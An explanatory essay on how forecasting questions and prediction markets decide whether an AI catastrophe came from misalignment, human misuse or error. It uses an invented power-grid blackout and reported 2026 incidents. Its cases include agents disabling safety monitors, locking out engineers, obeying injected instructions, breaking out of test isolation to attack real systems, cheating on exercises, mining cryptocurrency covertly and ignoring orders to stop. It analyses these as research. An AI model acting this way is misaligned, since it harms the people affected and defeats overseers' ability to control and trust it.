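# Separating misalignment from human misuse when resolving AI catastrophe questions

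## What a forecasting question must decide when an AI system causes harm

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and someone later resolves based on what happened. Some questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets are about AI catastrophes, such as whether an AI system will kill more than a certain number of people or do more than a certain amount of damage by a given date. A few cover only catastrophes that the AI system caused by acting against the people who built or ran it, and exclude harms that people told it to cause. To resolve one of these, someone has to determine whether the system acted against those people or was told to cause the harm.

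### How a question gets its answer

A question's resolution criteria state which facts make it resolve YES or NO, and they bind everyone. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, likens them to a legal contract. Forecasters rely on the wording when they agree to be scored, so if two careful readers interpret it differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the administrators can resolve a question, though for the few they consider most important, they name a "resolution council" of one or more people to decide. If the facts remain too unclear or the wording doesn't fit them, the administrators can close the question without an answer or scores.

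A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule, under which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability p expects to score 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. That increases with p, so the best report is 100%. Under a "proper" rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who reports 5% scores −0.05 if the answer is NO and −3.0 if it is YES, so once a catastrophe has happened, nearly the whole score depends on how the resolver classifies it.

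Forecasters therefore have to predict the label as well as the event:

P(YES) = P(catastrophe from misalignment) × P(resolver recognises it) + P(any other catastrophe) × P(resolver mistakes it for misalignment)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that a misaligned AI system kills enough people to meet a question's threshold, and expects the resolver to find adequate proof in half of such cases. Ignoring false alarms, the forecaster should enter 2%. A low forecast alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster expects AI to be safe or the evidence to be poor.

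### Why some questions count only misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer, operator and user did not want, or takes steps towards an aim that they did not want it to take. The second case includes a system that uses means all three had ruled out to pursue exactly the goal it was given. The developer trains the model, the operator deploys it and sets its limits, and the user gives it a task; one company can be all three. Misuse means that a person deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm. Error is harm from a mistake or malfunction, with nobody directing the harm and no unwanted aim behind it.

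Other writers define these categories differently. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, sorts disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved, the AI, or nobody in charge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies harms by the developer's intent. It defines misalignment as the AI "knowingly" causing harm the developer did not intend, but it uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover any reason that lies inside the model or its training. A loan-scoring system with a learned bias against a minority is misaligned under that definition, but would more naturally be an error under the one above, so two forecasting questions that both use the word "misalignment" can count different events.

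These harms are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by training models to refuse, vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model's weights (its learned numbers) from theft. Against misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and then treating the model as an untrusted insider with limited access. They think ordinary safety engineering would do much to prevent mistakes. A remedy for one harm can also make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, which makes sense if an AI that reliably does what people want will also help people who want to commit a massacre.

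A 10% forecast that counts misuse and misalignment together could be nine points of misuse and one of misalignment, or the reverse, and a government would want to spend its money quite differently in the two cases. One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* combines causes loosely in this way. It is about whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". In June 2026 the forecast stood at 25%, with 468 forecasters. The phrase "failure-mode" easily fits a misaligned system or a malfunction, but it fits less well when an AI tool does what a terrorist intends, since nothing in the tool has failed.

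In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, he argued, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself, and from then on the event looks much like a misaligned agent doing the same thing. The defences overlap too. Monitoring users needs much of the same machinery as monitoring models, and catching a model that changes its behaviour on some hidden cue is the same problem whether an attacker planted the cue or it arose in training. Ngo would rather speak of "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs, without asking who is in charge inside them. The point about monitoring seems right, but other remedies still differ, since vetting customers does nothing about a model that goes wrong inside its own developer's test. And if, as Ngo's argument suggests, the two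 kinds of event differ only in how they began, a resolver has to establish how the event began, which may be the least visible part of it.

### Two yes-or-no questions

The usual choice between "misuse" and "misalignment" combines two questions: whether a person directed the harm, and whether the AI went beyond what those responsible for it wanted. Any combination of answers is possible.

In an invented case, a laboratory trains a model, and a grid company runs it as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input between them. The agent balances supply and demand across a region, and a control-room engineer gives it the day's targets. One winter evening it opens a set of breakers, the region goes dark, and 120 people die. The example assumes that the agent caused the deaths; whether a storm would have brought the lines down anyway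 is a separate question. The variations below change one fact at a time.

If an employee of the company ordered the blackout and the agent obeyed, that is misuse, even if the directors are appalled. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) takes the same approach in coding 1,901 AI incidents. It allows for misuse by the deployer, the user or a third party, and its test is how someone used the system, not whether the system worked.

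Suppose instead that an outsider hid instructions in a weather bulletin that the agent reads (prompt injection). A person directed the harm, so this is misuse again. The second question is harder, because neither the laboratory nor the company nor the engineer wanted any of this, and a strict reader could answer yes to both. It seems better to ask whether the agent mistook the hidden text for a genuine instruction, though that may be impossible to find out. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract private data. They could not tell from the public record whether the model had missed the hostile commands or had recognized them and complied anyway.

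Next, suppose nobody ordered anything, and an hour before the blackout the agent switched off a safety monitor that kept blocking cheap power transfers. This is misalignment, because the company wanted cheap power but did not want the monitor off.

The agent may also have misread a sensor. Shah and colleagues use nearly this case as their example of a mistake. An agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage. Nobody wanted the outage either, but the second question concerns the aims and steps the agent chose, not their results.

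In the last version, both answers are yes. An employee intent on extortion orders the agent to cause a ten-minute outage in one district. The agent does so, but then, without being asked, it locks the engineers out of the controls to keep them from interfering, and the outage spreads.

| Did a person direct the harm? | Did the AI go beyond what those responsible wanted? | Result | The blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
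| Yes | No | Misuse | An employee orders it and the agent obeys |
| No | Yes | Misalignment | The agent switches off a monitor to reach its target |
| Yes | Yes | Both | An employee orders a short cut; the agent locks out the engineers |
| No | No | Neither (error) | The agent misreads a sensor |

"Those responsible" means the developer, operator and user together, and the second answer is yes only if none of them wanted the step. If defying the developer were enough for a yes, many cases of misuse would move into the "both" row.

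People who use only two categories disagree about where that row belongs. In a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rob Bensinger considers someone who tries to become dictator with an AI and fails to align it. Bensinger calls this an accident, because the would-be dictator's goals stop mattering once the AI can't be made to achieve them. Grace imagines business-strategy systems that make their owners rich while slowly taking over the world's resources, and an owner, Bob, who suspects this and buys one anyway. That outcome requires both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI, and Grace thinks it is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. A question that excludes every harm in which a person knowingly took part would exclude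 all of these cases, even the one in which the AI recruited the person.

The "neither" row causes a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by IISD (a sustainable-development institute), separates out malicious use but groups reliability problems and possible loss of control together as "malfunctions". That grouping answers only the first of the two questions. Krueger objected that "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable when the risk was obvious and the people in charge did not take it seriously. The table has no row for carelessness, because it records who steered towards the harm, not who is to blame. A grid company that skipped its testing is negligent whether the agent misread a sensor or disabled a monitor, but the two events belong in different rows.

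### Evidence that stands in for intent

The same breakers could open in the same order in the versions with an obedient agent, a duped agent, a disabled monitor and a bad sensor. These versions differ partly in what the people and the agent were trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. The people also have reasons to hide their intentions. An employee who gave the order can blame the machine, and a company facing lawsuits may prefer blaming a hacker or a faulty sensor to admitting that its agent worked around its controls. There is no agreed way to determine a model's aims from its weights, and the model's own account of them may be wrong.

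In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents, rating separately their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and their confidence in the explanation of why. They were usually more confident about who acted than about why. Their table groups the incidents into 16 rows. The first rating is high without qualification in 13 of them, while the second is high in only one, an economic experiment on pricing agents. They had excluded incidents of human-directed misuse, so the first rating would presumably be lower overall if those were included. The only row they rate low for who acted concerns an agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer, and an anonymous human operator later came forward.

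A resolver has to make do with things that people can observe.

**Instructions and logs** are the most direct evidence of whether a person directed the harm. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the operator's standing instructions, the user's prompts, any outside material the agent read, and a time-stamped record of its actions. For the blackout, these records would contain the employee's order or the doctored weather bulletin, if either existed. Public incident databases rarely hold any of this, since they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. The records may also not last long. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage.

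**The model's written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators look there for a motive. Anthropic's handling of its own incidents in 2026 shows the danger of relying on this text. Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. The prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and they broke into real companies' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*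 attributed the incidents to both operational security and alignment. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards the convenient answer, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed". The diagnosis had moved from the bottom row of the table to the second in about six weeks, although the transcripts were the same.

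Investigators can replay the event by restarting the model from a chosen point and changing what it sees to test whether it acts differently. If a false belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should stop it. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That counts against simple error as the cause. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which looks more like a mistake about permission, though Anthropic still called its conduct reckless. Replays measure what a model tends to do, but a resolver has to judge the one run that happened. A third model, for example, originally stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns.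 Replays also require the same model version and setup, which outsiders can get only from the developer.

**Confessions and court findings.** A confession by the grid employee would be strong evidence that a person directed the harm, and a conviction would be stronger. Neither would necessarily show whether the agent also did something unasked. An acquittal would show only that the prosecution failed to prove that someone gave the order. A model's "confession" is weaker evidence than a person's. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

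Making these decisions takes time. Metaculus tells question writers that it rejects questions likely to take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify more effort. Anthropic had the transcripts and the models, and still revised its answer after six weeks. Its agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the same incidents allows an initial eight weeks.

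## A market on 100 deaths or $1 billion that asks who planned the harm

A question writer can avoid some of this work by asking about something easier to observe than anyone's aims. Oleg Eterevsky did this in the rules for *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market on Manifold, where people bet mostly play money on future events. The answer depends largely on whether a human or the AI planned the harm. Eterevsky resolves the market and has promised not to bet on it.

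An incident must do at least $1 billion of damage, with each death counted as $10 million. A hundred deaths are therefore enough on their own, as are 50 deaths plus $500 million of other damage. The incident must be a single event that was directly caused by the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. Incidents caused by ordinary software bugs or by narrow models such as speech recognition don't qualify.

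Eterevsky gives five examples that would qualify:

- An aircraft flown by an AI crashes.
- A building designed by an AI collapses.
- A chatbot persuades 100 people to kill themselves.
- AI-led military hardware makes a strike that its operators did not intend, and that would not have happened under manual control.
- An AI-led cyberattack, impossible without the AI, takes down a service like Gmail.

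The crash and the collapse would normally be errors, while the strike could be an error or misalignment. A human attacker is probably behind the cyberattack, and the example doesn't rule that out.

By 30 October 2025, about 70 people had traded on the market, and its prices implied an 8% chance of such an incident by the end of 2025, 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030.

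### How the rule about tools developed

Eterevsky first dealt with human involvement in a passage on deepfakes and AI-generated libel. Harm doesn't count if people just use the AI as a tool, as they might use Photoshop, but it does count if humans start a campaign that an AI largely leads. If a year has a borderline case but no clear one, it resolves N/A, which voids the bets on that year.

In February 2025 a trader asked whether a disaster would count if someone had instructed an AI to cause it. Eterevsky replied that it "depends on who is planning the disaster". If a human orders the disaster "without specifying any details", it counts. If the human keeps overall control and uses the AI as a research assistant, it doesn't. The market's description now includes an AI-written summary of this reply, which changes the first condition to "without providing detailed planning or control". Someone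 who names a city and a date and leaves the rest to the AI has specified some details but has hardly provided a detailed plan, so the order would meet the summary's condition but not the original one.

In another comment, Eterevsky considered terrorists who use ChatGPT to build a bomb. That counts if ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb that makes a much bigger explosion possible, but not if they build a normal bomb that they could have made from a manual. Under the February reply, however, even an attack with a new type of bomb should resolve NO if the terrorists chose the target and ran the plot, because the model was their research assistant. The bomb comment seems to use a different test, whether the AI made possible something that people could not have done without it.

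Both tests measure how much the AI contributed, not whose aim it served. Suppose someone tells an agent to kill as many people as it can in a certain city, and the agent obediently chooses the method, place and time. The market would resolve YES, even though this is clearly misuse.

There is a good case for asking who planned the harm. Prompts and logs can show who chose the target and the method, so the resolver can often answer without knowing what anyone wanted. The test also fits Ngo's view that misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something by itself. If most AI catastrophes will start that way, a question that excludes such cases would miss most of what people are worried about.

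Some experimental evidence, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, suggests that ordinary people also care who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and asked them to rate the user and the AI as causes on separate scales from 0 to 100. About 50 people read each version. When the user ordered the hacking, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking, the AI averaged 80 and the user 51. The AI's rating did not differ significantly when it also chose the goal.

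In the middle version, however, the user's goal was innocent. Eterevsky's rule is most surprising when a user orders a harm and leaves the planning to the AI, and none of these versions included that case. People might well blame that user more than the AI. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, Carro and Lagnado found average blame of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

The planning test is flawed because better agents will do more of the planning whether or not they are aligned, so the market's price could rise just because criminals have more capable, perfectly obedient agents. It is a mistake to read the 71% as the chance that an AI will turn on the people running it, and readers can't tell from the price how large the error is.

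### Carlini's question about fault

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) has roughly 30 questions for readers. In one, readers estimate how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars of damage, an AI system would cause within three days. The Manifold market *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses the same wording. The AI must be the "primary cause", which Carlini suggests judging by who is "legally (or morally) at fault".

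Carlini would count deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault, and the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no human reviewed. But if an engineer works with an AI known to be fallible, then reviews and signs off on the design, Carlini considers any failure the engineer's fault.

Under this test, the person who orders a massacre is at fault, so the deaths don't count, even if an agent did all the planning. The two writers' views on human review are much closer. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in 2024, a commenter suggested that ChatGPT might have written the bug. Eterevsky was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. If humans had failed to check on the AI when their contract required it, that would be "a clear YES".

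Carlini put misuse in a separate question, which Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) reproduces. It is about whether an AI can make non-experts significantly better at things like cyberattacks or building biological weapons. An AI that is only a "somewhat better search engine" doesn't count, much like in Eterevsky's rule about bombs.

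Even the person who wrote the fault test can easily lose track of it. Carlini (2025), reviewing the first answers, noticed that most respondents doubted AI would help non-experts much, but that most also gave damage figures above a few billion dollars. Carlini guessed that these people expected experts to cause damage with AI systems. But under the question's wording, those experts would be at fault, so the damage would not count.

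In December 2025, the damage question on Manifold showed a 64% chance of the lowest band, below 100 deaths or $100 million, but only three people had traded on it.

### Negligence is also fault

Carlini's test is useful because courts and inquiries already decide who is at fault, often with powers to demand records that a resolver will never have. It also excludes harm that people ordered. Its weakness is that people can be at fault without directing anything.

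*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes the state's general rule that people are responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The grid company that skipped its testing would be at fault for lack of ordinary care. If that fault excludes the deaths from the count, the question excludes cases of misalignment as well as misuse. It might exclude most cases of misalignment, since an agent that kills 100 people has probably got past someone who should have been more careful.

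A literal reading of "legally at fault" is even worse. The bill became California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", but may still blame another person or company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts that Air Canada had tried a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. If the law always puts fault on people and companies, no AI can be legally at fault and the answer to Carlini's question is always zero.

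Carlini can't have meant that human negligence rules out AI fault. A firm that builds a bridge to an AI's design without any human review has surely been negligent, yet Carlini counts the collapse as the AI's fault. "Fault" here seems to mean something closer to "no human checked".

The words "or morally" allow a resolver to ignore the courts, but moral judgments depend on how someone tells the story. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, people rated the user as less of a cause but did not lower their rating of the AI. When the human and the AI swapped roles and the actions stayed the same, people rated the human as more of a cause.

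A jury verdict against Tesla shows how "primary cause" works when several parties share the fault. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was looking for a dropped phone on the floor when the car ran a stop sign, hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had argued that the driver alone was at fault, according to CBT News, and a judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

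Nobody wanted this crash, so it was not misuse. But the driver bore most of the fault, and Carlini's test would probably exclude the death. The remaining third of the fault went to Tesla, and none to the software. The plaintiffs' main complaints were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. These complaints are about how careful the company was, so they don't help much in deciding whether an AI pursued something nobody wanted.

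Future court judgments on the largest harms might not address fault. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has a threshold that includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Above it, developers of the most powerful models would be liable even if nobody proved negligence or a defect, and they could not use as a defence that a model "acted on its own". A court could order a developer to pay for harm from a bioweapon attack or a runaway agent without deciding who was at fault.

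### When a human signs off

Carlini's rule about the engineer seems fair when the engineer has the time and information to find the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when people lack them. A human operator can take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators had wrongly inferred it from the level in a tank.

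A person who reviews an agent's work can easily end up in this position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 of an agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour shift, that is 96 seconds per proposal. The book treats these approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the party the agent acts for.

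Carlini's rule has a worse consequence for a question about misalignment, because the better an agent is at deceiving its reviewers, the less likely the harm is to count. Suppose an agent writes a plan so that a tired engineer will miss the dangerous step. If the engineer signs it, the rule makes the deaths the engineer's fault.

### The grid blackout under both tests

The hypothetical blackout killed 120 people, which is equivalent to $1.2 billion under Eterevsky's conversion and would add 0.12 thousand deaths under Carlini's text. The table assumes the agent runs on a model advanced enough to qualify under both texts. It includes two versions of the employee's order because the amount of detail in the order matters under Eterevsky's text. It also includes a version in which an engineer approves the plan.

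| The blackout | Category | Eterevsky | Carlini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee orders it and the agent works out how | Misuse | YES | Not counted |
| An employee tells the agent which breakers to open and when | Misuse | NO | Not counted |
| An outsider hides instructions in a weather bulletin | Misuse | Unclear | Not counted |
| The agent switches off a safety monitor | Misalignment | YES | Counted, unless fault means legal fault |
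| The agent misreads a sensor | Error | YES | Counted, unless fault means legal fault |
| An engineer reviews and approves the agent's dangerous plan | Misalignment or error | Probably NO or N/A | Not counted |
| An employee orders a short cut and the agent locks out the engineers | Both | Probably YES | Unclear |

Small factual details could change some of these answers. If the employee could have opened the same breakers by hand, the blackout might have happened without the AI, and Eterevsky would have to resolve NO. The sensor case would also resolve NO if an older automatic controller would have reacted to the bad reading in the same way.

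The weather bulletin case is unclear if the hidden text is a full list of switching commands, because two of Eterevsky's rules conflict. The outsider did all the planning and used the agent as a tool, which makes it a NO. But Eterevsky also wrote that an incident due to "unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI" is a YES, and the company running this agent intended none of it.

In the last row, the employee specified a district and a duration, so the short outage by itself might not count under Eterevsky's criteria. But the agent alone planned the lockout that made the outage spread. Under Carlini's criteria, someone has to decide whether the employee or the agent was the primary cause. A court could reasonably hold the employee responsible for everything that followed from a criminal order, but a resolver who cares about AI behaviour would probably choose the agent.

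A writer who wants to exclude misuse can instead ask whether a human meant harm. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* excludes any agent that a human deployed "with an intent to cause damage", however little of the planning the human did. If the instructions were harmless, it doesn't matter how closely the agent followed them. This rule would exclude the first two blackouts in the table and count the safety monitor. It would also count the misread sensor, so it doesn't separate misalignment from error. The market also excludes buggy code that a human approved, which brings back the problem with sign-offs. In April 2026 the price was 21%, with seven traders. The resolver has to judge a person's intent on the balance of the evidence, which Eterevsky's planning test mostly didn't require.

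## Questions that ask what the developers, or the AI itself, intended

Eterevsky's test depends on who planned the harm, and Carlini's depends on who was at fault. Other question writers ask directly about intentions. Some ask what the developers or operators wanted or expected, which documents can partly show. Others ask what the AI itself was trying to do, and they have to decide how much proof of that to require.

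### What the developers wanted

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a market on whether such an incident will cause over $100 million of damage in 2026. Under its AI-written description, a system is out of control if it operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The market resolves NO if the system was "operating as designed" or if the damage came from human misuse. In May 2026 the price was 25%, with 26 traders.

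Any of the three conditions is enough, and almost every expensive error meets the first, since no developer intends an agent to misread a sensor. The description's background section mentions a chatbot whose made-up answer wiped out $100 billion of shareholder value within hours. Nobody intended that answer, and the market counts economic harm from market disruptions, so a similar error in 2026 should resolve YES. But a later passage contrasts hallucinations (made-up outputs) and poor design with "true loss of control", and a resolver could rely on either passage. One trader found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident in which the AI couldn't also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. That trader was evidently thinking of an escape, and anyone who has errors like the chatbot's in mind should give YES a much higher probability.

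The exclusion for systems operating as designed works for a thermostat, because its designer chose what it does, but nobody chooses most of what a large model does. Developers reward some behaviour in training and then find out what the model has learned. If the grid agent's developer rewarded it for cheap power and it learned to switch off anything that interfered, opposing lawyers could dispute whether that behaviour was part of the design or a defect.

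Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* resolves YES if a major AI (one close to the state of the art) that nobody trained to be harmful does significant harm, or attempts to, and this becomes public. The creator reads "attempts" liberally, so a chatbot that started advising people against security updates would count even with no plan behind the advice. Occasional dumb advice would not count. An AI that a graduate student trained to escape toy sandboxes (closed test environments) and that then escaped a real one would not count either, because the market is about "spontaneously developing harmful goals" and not about unexpected skill.

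Training records are easier to check than aims, but this rule has no exclusion for misuse. If a criminal gets an ordinary model to attack a hospital, the model does harm that nobody trained it to do, which points to YES under the main rule. Only the remark about spontaneous goals supports NO.

Events have probably already met this market's conditions for a YES. One of its examples of a YES is a chatbot whose outputs let it run any code on the servers that host it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test agents that got around their isolation in July 2026 while trying to cheat on security exercises. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that "no human directed" these actions. A training run behind the main model had reinforced elaborate cheating, so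 in a sense OpenAI had accidentally trained the model towards this. But the graduate student in the creator's example of an exclusion did so deliberately, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The market's price was already 89% in July 2025, a year before the incident.

When a question is this loosely worded, people can also disagree about how many times it has come true. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists three cases from about three weeks. One agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code. A second deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she kept telling it to stop. The third, a Chinese agent called ROME from researchers affiliated with Alibaba, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) adds that ROME opened covert network tunnels during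 training. ROME may not have been close enough to the state of the art to count, and a resolver might not consider deleted emails significant harm.

### What the operators could foresee

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* is a market on when a rogue AI will cause at least a million deaths. The AI must act unexpectedly, in ways its operators could not reasonably have predicted. Incidents don't count if the operators knew of the risks and ignored them, or if the AI was merely a tool for human decisions. Eight traders had put the chance of such an event by 2100 at 78%.

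Emails and risk assessments can show what operators knew, so a resolver might be able to apply this test, but it excludes some clear cases of misalignment. Suppose the laboratory warned the grid company that its agent sometimes switches off safety monitors, and the company ran it anyway. If the agent then switches them off and people die, the deaths don't count. They would count if the laboratory had given no warning, even though the agent would have done the same thing.

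Such warnings are now common. Developers publish "system cards" that describe a model's tests and known faults. When Anthropic reassessed its 2026 security incidents, it found the behaviour more severe than anything in its earlier cards, but not a new kind of failure. The cards had already described models that rationalised bad conduct or took reckless steps to finish a task. A company that deploys such a model has therefore had some notice. The market's background section also cites researchers who warn that misaligned AI could be catastrophic.

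Unforeseen errors do count. The market also adds together deaths from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days, so enough deaths from unrelated medical and transport failures could resolve a question about "rogue" AI.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its fine print requires only that the AI behave unexpectedly. This is broader than the word "malfunction", which suggests error and may not seem to cover an agent that skilfully deceives its operators. The fine print excludes disasters that a human ordered and those due to human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. The negligence exclusion could remove most cases of misalignment, much as Carlini's fault test could.

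The forecasts suggest that many people answered the question in the title without applying the detailed resolution criteria. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 80%, based on 141 forecasters. Eterevsky's market, which had the same thresholds but looser exclusions, was at 71% for the end of 2030. Metaculus' deadline is a year later and its forecasters are different people, but one would still expect its extra exclusions to make its figure lower.

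### Proof of malice

Rules about what people intended do not easily separate misalignment from error, because people intend neither. A question writer who wants to count only misalignment may therefore ask what the AI intended.

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* had two options for incidents directly attributable to a misaligned agent. One required a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, and the other a cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of sensitive data. The market's creator, ProjectVictory, promised to be strict about both. Someone had to have "unambiguously demonstrated" that the AI "acted maliciously and intentionally", in pursuit of goals that its user or developers had not intended.

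The trader WilliamGunn objected that nothing would ever resolve YES, because "this stuff is never direct and unambiguous", and that the result would reflect the resolver more than the question. WilliamGunn suggested wording such as "Will I believe that...", so that people would at least know whose judgement they were betting on. ProjectVictory replied that the rules were deliberately strict to keep out speculation and rumours, and that the market basically required official confirmation that an AI was directly involved, for example that an AI had written the faulty code. Investigators can often confirm an AI's involvement, but the market's rule for misaligned agents also requires proof of why the AI acted as it did.

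ProjectVictory had made this market as a stricter alternative to Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, which resolves according to the judgment of Rob Toews, the investor who made the prediction. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction wrong. A state-sponsored group had used Claude to hack organisations that year, but Toews excluded this because the hackers had set the goals. Toews required only that an AI act on its own goals in conflict with its users' intentions, and did not require harm or formal proof. If no public incident in 2025 met even that standard, ProjectVictory's two options should have resolved NO as well.

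In May 2025, however, their prices were 47% and 46%. ProjectVictory had commented on Toews' market that stricter criteria would justify betting it down to 20%. The traders on the stricter market don't seem to have given the word "unambiguously" much weight, though there were only 27 of them.

Even perfect evidence of an AI's reasoning might not satisfy ProjectVictory's rule, because a misaligned AI need not be malicious. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote, in text published by OpenAI, that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, that this was "arguably unauthorized", and that its goal was still a solution. This is about as explicit as such evidence gets. It shows that the agent recognised a limit but wanted the answer to an exercise, not to hurt anybody. An AI that killed people because they were in the way of a mundane objective would be no more malicious than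 this agent.

An agent also may not know that its victims are real. In a UK government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the situation was fictional, it intended the attack but not real harm.

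### Reports that an AI "may have" deceived people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, wrote a much looser question about an AI's intentions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts and three forecasters with excellent track records. They wanted to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction. One expert proposed an event in which a deployed AI does "something bad/deceptive" and a fault analysis finds that it wasn't a mistake.

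The finished question, ZD30, resolves YES if at least one of three things happens by 2030:

1. An AI from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers did not intend, and the company, a government or a regulator investigates. The investigation reports that the AI deceived its developers or deployers, or may have done so. Concealment counts, even if it is passive.
2. An AI from one of those laboratories takes an unintended action that does at least $10,000 of damage, and an expert panel concludes that it was hiding its plan from human observers or deceiving them about it.
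3. A top laboratory publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created engaged in "deceptive" behaviour, "intentional misrepresentation" of its goals or intentions, or something equivalent.

The third route leaves out most of what the expert proposed. The AI need not be deployed or do anything bad, and nobody has to rule out a mistake.

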